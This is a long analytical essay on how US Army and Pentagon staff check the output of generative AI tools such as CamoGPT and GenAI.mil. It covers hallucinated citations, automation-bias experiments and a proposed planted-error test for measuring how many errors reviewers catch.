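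*Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025) is advice on CamoGPT and NIPRGPT that the Center for Army Lessons Learned published in March 2025. Its main safeguard is that a subject matter expert always reviews and validates the answers. That is good advice for a summary of a manual, but it is harder to follow for some of the tasks the paper suggests. In one sample prompt, the user asks the tool to go through a brigade's maintenance records and identify communications equipment that could fail during a 30-day operation. An expert can check that the records exist and that the reasoning is sensible, but cannot know whether the forecast was right until the 30 days are over.

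Pharathikoune also describes CamoGPT as a platform that uses data analytics to optimise maintenance and supply, whereas Comanse describes it as a chatbot that hosts general-purpose language models. The difference matters for review because a supply officer who believes the tool has calculated a convoy's fuel use will check it less carefully than one who knows a language model may have guessed it, as Donovan did with movement times at the War College.

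The Army's earlier guidance was looser. A June 2024 memo from its chief information officer, *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, requires a "robust review process" for these tools because they can hallucinate, but says only that the process "may include" human expertise. Under a literal reading, an office could comply with an automated check alone, although that was probably not the intention.

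In 2025 WIRED reported that the Army was using CamoGPT to search its training material for content on diversity. There is no known count of the passages it wrongly flagged or missed, and it is unclear how thoroughly people checked the ones it flagged. Reviewers can remove false alarms, such as "diversity of terrain", by reading the flagged passages, but to estimate how many the tool missed, they would have to read a random sample of the material it did not flag.

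### One sentence out of three paragraphs

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth writes the manuals that tell soldiers how the Army fights. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of its writers, described how his team fed some initial thoughts into an AI tool to get more material for an idea. The tool produced three paragraphs, and the team used one sentence, which McMahan called "really powerful and useful".

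If the paragraphs had five sentences each, the acceptance rate was one in 15, or about 7%. The writers were looking for ideas, so they may have dropped the other 14 sentences for being dull or repeating what the team already knew, rather than for containing errors. This is also a single case, which McMahan presumably chose because it was a good story. He gave no rate for more routine work, such as rewriting a passage so that a high-school student can follow it, where the writers probably keep much more.

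DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine* pointed out that the Army's release did not name the tools. Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* supplies most of that information. The doctrine writers began with CamoGPT and moved on to the commercial models on GenAI.mil, among which Task & Purpose lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. ChatGPT only joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, so anyone who used the platform before then was using Gemini. For data from exercises, McMahan uses Vantage, on which staff college students built their wargaming agent. It is not known which tool wrote the three paragraphs.

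The directorate's head, Richard Creed, requires people to review every line that a language model produces. Some of the writers' questions lead to answers that are hard to check. McMahan said he can give a tool 10, 20 or 30 reports and ask what is always the case in them. If the tool answered that units always lost radio contact while crossing a river, one report of a unit that kept contact would make the answer false, so a reviewer might have to read all 30 reports to check that single line.

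The writers are better placed to check AI output than staff in most offices. A manual traditionally takes years to write, and McMahan said the writers take the language they develop to experts for a second check. They need that check because, according to Task & Purpose, they aren't necessarily experts on every subject they cover. Each division of the directorate is also to have a "master gunner", someone highly qualified in using AI tools. The master gunner can help with prompts and will know how the tools tend to fail, but won't necessarily notice a factual error about a subject such as Arctic warfare.

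### Invented sources and misread ones

Invented sources are the hallucination that McMahan and his colleagues see most often. He gave the example of a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones, which the writers would look for and find did not exist.

An invented source is easy to catch because the writer only has to check whether the article appears in the journal's index for the cited year. The check is quick, has a clear answer, and requires no knowledge of the article's subject.

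A misread source passes this test. Suppose the article exists and Colonel Jones wrote that a brigade can cross a river in a night if it already holds the far bank, but the draft cites him without that condition. The author, title and year are correct, and the page number may be too. To find the error, the writer has to read the passage and recognise that the missing condition matters. The outdated manual behind one doctrine test question was even harder to catch, since a tool can quote an old manual perfectly.

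This difference affects what we can conclude from McMahan's observation. If a draft had 100 citations, including 10 that were invented and 10 that misrepresented their source, writers who looked up every citation might find all 10 inventions but only two of the misreadings. They would see five times as many invented sources as misread ones, though the draft had equal numbers of both, and all eight errors they missed would be misreadings. The error that reviewers report most often may therefore be the one that matters least in the finished manual.

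Fixing this takes time. Looking up 100 citations at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes. If finding and reading the passage behind each of the 90 real ones takes 15 minutes, that adds 22 and a half hours. A doctrine writer can spend that long on a manual that the whole Army will use, but someone answering an email before lunch can't, and should probably cite fewer sources.

### GenAI.mil and its sources

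GenAI.mil brought these tools to almost the whole department. It launched with Gemini, for unclassified work, including work with sensitive information. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported more than a million unique users after nearly two months. In September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave the latest figure, more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). The numbers in between are hard to compare. On 12 June, Michael said that one and a half million people were using AI every day. Two weeks later, CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million had used GenAI.mil since its launch. Michael's figure was probably also a running total, since it is unlikely that nearly everyone who had tried the platform was using it daily.

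The early users who spoke to DefenseScoop described using AI for ordinary paperwork, such as award packages, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal drafted whole standard operating procedures from his own outline and said the AI covered things he hadn't considered. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans said the results were fine, except that they lacked doctrinal terms and included some generic filler. Both warned that the output could be wrong, and the corporal stressed proofreading and fact-checking, but neither described finding an error.

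GenAI.mil also changed where the answers come from. The defense official who praised the users' own document sets said Google's tool drew by default on stored web pages, which he called "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch this off, but he thought most wouldn't know to look for the setting. A Google representative pointed to a document on how the company curates its index but did not answer specific questions.

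"Catastrophic" is probably too strong, because current web pages can correct a model's outdated knowledge and the tool reportedly marks its sources. But users who rely on web pages have to check whether the source is reliable as well as whether the answer matches it, while those working from their own documents only have to check the match.

On 26 June 2026, CDAO closed the standalone version of GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and began moving its data into GenAI.mil. This should make GenAI.mil's answers about policy more accurate, but an employee who wants to check an answer may end up using the platform that produced it. They can still check it properly by reading the policy itself rather than asking the chatbot whether its answer was right.

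*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in the portal on 31 August. Users can now have one model check another's draft with little effort. If two models give different dates for an event, the user knows to look it up. Matching dates are weaker evidence that the date is right, since both models may repeat an error from the same web pages.

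### Thousands of agents

In January 2026, the Marine Corps still listed tools for building agents among GenAI.mil's future features. By 23 April, staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Stanley testified in May that the number was just over 60,000, and CDAO wrote of hundreds of thousands in June, so officials were probably counting different things. Many of these agents are likely to be simple chatbots with standing instructions for one task. ChatGPT's version, called a custom GPT, is meant for repeated work such as filling in travel forms.

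Agents could improve review, because an office can test one thoroughly before 200 people use it. If an agent for travel forms contains an old allowance, correcting it once fixes every later form, but until someone notices, all 200 people will get the same wrong figure. Nothing published shows how many agents have been tested.

Some agents also replace the people who used to catch mistakes. Army recruiters can ask the chatbot Staff Sgt. Star, instead of a more experienced colleague, which waiver an applicant needs. The chatbot draws on approved Army guidance. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that it reduces demands on senior recruiters. It may well give better answers than a busy colleague, but the senior recruiter who might have noticed something odd about the case no longer hears about it.

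### Who has to check

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) gives the clearest rule on review for GenAI.mil. Users must critically evaluate and verify any output before using it for official purposes, and they are accountable for whatever they make with it. This repeats Task Force Lima's rule that a human is always accountable and adds an explicit duty to verify. Like that rule, the message doesn't specify how to check a product, and it doesn't require a record of the check. For public affairs work, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) also requires staff to verify that official information is appropriate for release before they publish it.

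Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, lists failure to verify as a common error and advises users to check every fact, citation and figure independently. It also wrongly expands NIPRGPT as "Non-Classified Internet Protocol General Purpose Toolkit". The R stands for "router", and GPT for "generative pre-trained transformer". It is unclear who wrote the guide or whether they used AI, and the mistake is harmless, but it shows how someone reading quickly can miss a plausible error among accurate statements.

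When GenAI.mil launched, several users complained about receiving almost no training. Michael said that by June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That is one in 30 of the platform's 1.5 million users. Asked about the risk of mistakes, he said that there were guardrails and compared the rules to those for a web browser, which also forbid certain uses. Such rules can address misuse, but they don't help an employee who follows them and still receives a false answer.

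### Hours saved

The published results for GenAI.mil are about time savings. Michael described employees who load their papers into it and produce a draft of a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. It is unclear whether he was describing a measured case or whether the five hours include checking.

Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, gave a similar account in April. He said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and told him it was the best they had written in five years. He didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't check it for errors, and the praise came from the team that produced it.

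Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains and compared the task to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. He is right that adding up the benefits across millions of users would be hard, but measuring a single task is much easier. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, gave figures for two agents that his team had built. One cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and the other cut a reporting process for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk's account gives no error rates for either agent, and these matter more here than they did for Word because an agent can add text that nobody wrote.

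The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely flagged it as carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The article attributes the account to the Pentagon, but the details need better confirmation because The Western Journal is a partisan outlet and the article features the head of a company that sells a rival kind of military AI. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, said that an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report. He didn't name the chatbot, which may have had nothing to do with GenAI.mil. If the account is accurate, the analyst and any other reviewers missed the error, and somebody noticed it before the boarding. It is unclear who noticed it or what made them doubt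 the report.

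## Why so little is published and how review could be tested

None of the exercises and trials described so far has produced a published figure for the share of errors that officers find in AI-written staff work. Several organisers had most of what they needed to calculate one, including the drafts, the finished products and people who knew the right answers. Their reasons for not doing so are mostly ordinary, and a test that avoids these obstacles would not be expensive.

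### What keeps results out of sight

Much command data is secret because it often shows where forces are at that moment. The War College's week with US Army North was also secret. GAO wrote in a footnote to its 2025 audit that other positive examples from the experiments were classified, but it did not mention any classified failures. Secrecy can also keep results from people who took part. GAO found that once someone marks data as closed to foreigners, the marking is hard to change, even if it was too strict. A British officer who checked AI-written plans in an American experiment might therefore never see how well the reviewers did.

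Classification is a weaker reason for withholding a percentage. The Air Force published viability scores for the plans in DASH-3, and a detection rate would reveal little more. (An enemy might like to know that tired staffs overlook swapped phase lines, but could probably guess.)

Unnamed vendors are another obstacle. The Air Force kept the companies in its DASH sprints anonymous. Officials told GAO they worried about becoming dependent on one contractor's AI software, which CDAO was using in its experiments, but GAO's audit names neither the software nor the contractor. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from combining results. If one exercise shows that a tool invents unit names and another shows that reviewers miss invented names, outsiders can't tell whether both exercises used the same tool.

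Most of the experiments last a week or two, and the software keeps changing between them. XVIII Airborne Corps officials told GAO that they had developed 62 software updates in ten months, or about one every five days. An error rate measured in March may not apply to the version in use in April, which makes a slow, formal evaluation of the tool unattractive. Reviewers change much less from month to month, so the frequent updates are a weaker reason not to measure them.

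Even the official audit relies on self-reported successes in volume and speed. U.S. Central Command told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting methods from a GIDE event. The corps's targeting team had processed 55 targets a day, and officials believed the number could reach 5,000 with advanced AI. That increase would cut the average time between targets from 26 minutes to 17 seconds. GAO gives no accuracy figure for either command.

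Organisers probably measure speed because it is easy to measure. A computer records when a draft appeared and when someone approved it, whereas counting errors requires a person who knows the right answer and has time to check the draft against it. Units also have little incentive to publish their reviewers' mistakes. Wilcox and Pfaff wrote that units keep experimenting with inadequate systems and publish the results in the hope of attracting a vendor with something better. Publishing a tool's faults may therefore help a unit get a better tool, but publishing how many faults its own officers missed would mainly embarrass it.

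### What the auditors found

GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands and found that the organisers of GIDE, Scarlet Dragon and similar experiments had often gathered lessons but not shared them widely. Officials of the XVIII Airborne Corps said that other organisations would struggle to copy their approach without formally documented guidelines. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a way to consolidate and share such lessons, and the Pentagon agreed. In July 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, meaning it had not confirmed any action, though some may have been under way.

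The audit was about sharing data and lessons, so the Pentagon could carry out this recommendation in full without anyone measuring how well reviewers catch errors. If no experiment records how many errors its reviewers missed, the Pentagon has no lesson about that to share. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) looked at a different part of the same programme and assessed how well the department was modernising the way it exchanges information with allies and other partners.

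The Army has more evidence than it has published. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports after several tests of the Next Generation Command and Control system, including users' observations and recommendations. GAO summarised one of these reports, on an event in January and February 2026. The testers saw advances in AI applications and other areas, and wanted future tests to focus on poor connections, data translation and resilience. GAO's summary does not mention, in either the results or the plans, how soldiers check the AI's output. But professional testers at these events already record what users do, so the Army could have them count the AI errors that users miss without creating a new organisation.

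Scale AI, which sells Donovan, has complained that AI wargaming is "weakly instrumented", meaning that organisers record too little of what happens. Its proposals include common standards for capturing data and logging what models do, with the Pentagon's test office and CDAO in charge of the standards for evaluation. That division makes sense because a company shouldn't design the test of its own product.

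### Experiments on people who judge AI advice

Researchers have measured how people respond to wrong advice from a machine, though mostly on tasks simpler than checking an order. The best military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more, with ten or seven seconds to look. Once the cadet had answered, an AI or a human analyst usually offered an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the cadet could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

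In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. These percentages are hard to interpret because Kahn and colleagues seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 easier rounds would have included advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516. If they did include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 45% would be a poor measure of distrust.

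The 3.9% is also a poor measure of review because about half of the rounds it counts had correct advice. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it.

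The task is much more like confirming a label in Scarlet Dragon than reviewing a document. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer who receives a finished draft usually has no answer of their own to compare it with, so the experiment may understate how often officers would follow a wrong draft. The experiment also did not test omissions.

In the larger civilian study behind it, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries did the task. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a middling background, and 16% for those who knew most. A short AI course could therefore make officers more inclined to follow a machine, even if a longer one would make them less inclined. That is speculative, because the study compared different people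 and did not train anyone. Switching also includes taking good advice, so a lower rate isn't always better.

A medical study is a closer match to staff work. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal adequately with the errors. If that range covers the four errors, the detection rate was between 25% and 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

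Like a section chief at Fort Polk, these doctors were professionals checking fluent text in their own field, and they would have been accountable for it. However, a reply to a patient is much shorter than an order, and one doctor reads it alone. The sample was also small and came from one hospital system. Still, the result counts against relying on participants' impressions, because 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

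Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. An officer who has seen ten good drafts in a row is in much the same position as those radiologists, although reading an order is unlike reading an image.

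Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on notes that software writes from doctors' speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. The method is similar to the one at Fort Polk, where the staff also turned speech into a draft. People who know what the speaker meant have an advantage over people who check ideas that a machine generated. Omissions were particularly hard to find in these notes too.

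Acceptance rates are easier to get than detection rates. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from a hospital system's audit logs that 75 health workers used 19.4% of the AI's drafts over ten months. An armed service could measure this for its AI office assistants if it kept the logs and drafts. Users of NIPRGPT lost theirs when it closed.

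### A test with planted errors

The simplest way to know how many errors a draft contains is to plant them. The test doesn't need secret data, because it can use the sample mission on Route South Dakota, which comes from a public handbook. A staff college can run the test in a day or two, and it doesn't have to name the vendor because it is testing the reviewers.

1. Write a correct brigade order from a division's order, a map and a list of units. Two experienced planners check it until neither finds anything wrong.
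2. Plant errors of several kinds, in separate paragraphs so that finding one doesn't give away the next. Keep a key that lists each error and how much harm it would do.
3. Prepare machine-written and human-written drafts of similar length and format, with the same errors in both.
4. Assign reviewers to drafts by lot. Some should be specialists in the subject and some not, and within each group half get 20 minutes and half get two hours.
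5. Record every change, when the reviewer made it, and which documents they opened.
6. Score four things: which planted errors the reviewer found, whether the repair was right, how many correct statements they flagged, and how long they took. A panel then looks at the false alarms, because some may be real errors that the planners overlooked.

The errors should differ in how hard they are to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check. A test with only misspelt unit names would therefore flatter the reviewers. Here is an invented result for ten specialists with 20 minutes each, whose drafts contained two errors of every kind:

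| Planted error | What would reveal it | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit name | The list of units | 20 | 20 |
| Swapped phase lines | The map | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong march time | A calculation | 20 | 17 |
| Condition dropped from a task | The division's order | 20 | 16 |
| Missing task | The division's order, or knowing what the mission needs | 20 | 9 |
| All | | 100 | 80 |

The detection rate is 80%, but another hundred errors would give a slightly different figure. A 95% interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, one standard formula (Wilson's) gives

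$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.819 \pm 0.081}{1.038}$$

or about 71% to 87%.

Reviewers caught all 20 wrong unit names, but a commander can't conclude from this that wrong names never get through. If reviewers missed 14% of wrong names on average, they would still catch all 20 about one time in 20, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. The result for missing tasks matters more, because reviewers overlooked 11 of the 20, which the overall catch rate of 80% doesn't show.

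These calculations treat the errors as independent, which they aren't quite. A careful reviewer will catch nearly all of their ten and a hasty one will miss several. If the correlation between one reviewer's results is 0.2, the 100 errors carry only as much information as

$$\frac{100}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 36$$

independent ones, and the interval widens to between 64% and 90%. More reviewers help more than more errors per reviewer.

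Comparing two conditions takes more people. Suppose the true detection rate is 80% with two hours and 60% with 20 minutes. To have an 80% chance of showing a difference, the test needs about 80 independent errors in each condition, or about 220 after the same correction. That means 22 reviewers in each condition, or 44 in total, which is feasible because the Army college's division exercise had 61 students. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would take more than 160 people in total. Having each person review one draft under each condition would reduce these numbers, because it removes some of the variation between people.

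If the test didn't count false alarms, reviewers could score better just by flagging more statements. For example, in a draft with 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, one reviewer might flag eight wrong statements and two correct ones, while another flags nine wrong and 30 correct. The second has the higher detection rate. But if each flag takes five minutes to settle, the first reviewer's flags take 50 minutes and the second's take more than three hours. If the second reviewer also changes three of the 30 correct statements to wrong ones, the order goes out with four errors, one missed and three introduced, compared with two after the first reviewer's check.

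The human-written drafts show whether the problem has anything to do with AI. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in both kinds of draft, they need more time or better checklists for all their work. If they catch 80% in the human drafts but 65% in the AI drafts, they may be trusting the AI too much, or its smooth prose may make mistakes harder to notice. Organisers can separate these explanations by giving two groups the same text and telling one that a captain wrote it and the other that a model did. Horowitz and Kahn similarly kept the description of the adviser identical except for whether it was an AI or a person.

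### When reviewers expect errors

The main objection to the test is that people search harder when they expect planted errors. An officer who has volunteered for an experiment on checking won't review an order the way they would review a routine one late at night. The test would then overstate the share of errors caught in ordinary work, perhaps by a lot.

Reviewers' alertness during a test should distort comparisons between conditions less than it distorts the detection rate itself. If alertness raises detection under both time limits, the test can still show that 20 minutes is too short. But if reviewers are alert enough to catch almost everything under both limits, the test will miss a difference that matters in the field.

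A better way to test review is to hide errors in normal work. At the start of a long exercise, the organisers announce that a few products will contain planted errors, but not which ones or when. Most drafts are clean, so reviewers get used to finding nothing. This also makes the test closer to reviewing the output of a good tool. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so a draft with ten errors may keep reviewers more alert than a good tool would.

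Testing with realistically rare errors takes many more reviews. With ten errors in each draft, ten reviews are enough to cover 100 planted errors, but with one error in every tenth draft it takes 1,000. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before an order reaches troops who will act on it. A sensible programme would probably test drafts with many errors first and drafts with few errors later, to see how far the detection rate drops. Organisers can also measure the effect of expecting errors by warning only half of the reviewers about them.

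Researchers can also estimate the detection rate without planting errors, by having two officers check the same real draft separately. Suppose the first finds 16 errors, the second finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The first officer caught 10 of the second's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If 16 errors are half of the total, the draft had about 32. Together the officers found 26, so both missed about six.

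This estimate assumes that the officers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice both will find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed errors too low. The method also can't reveal an omission that neither officer would think of. But it needs only a second reader and a saved draft, so a brigade could try it on its next rotation.
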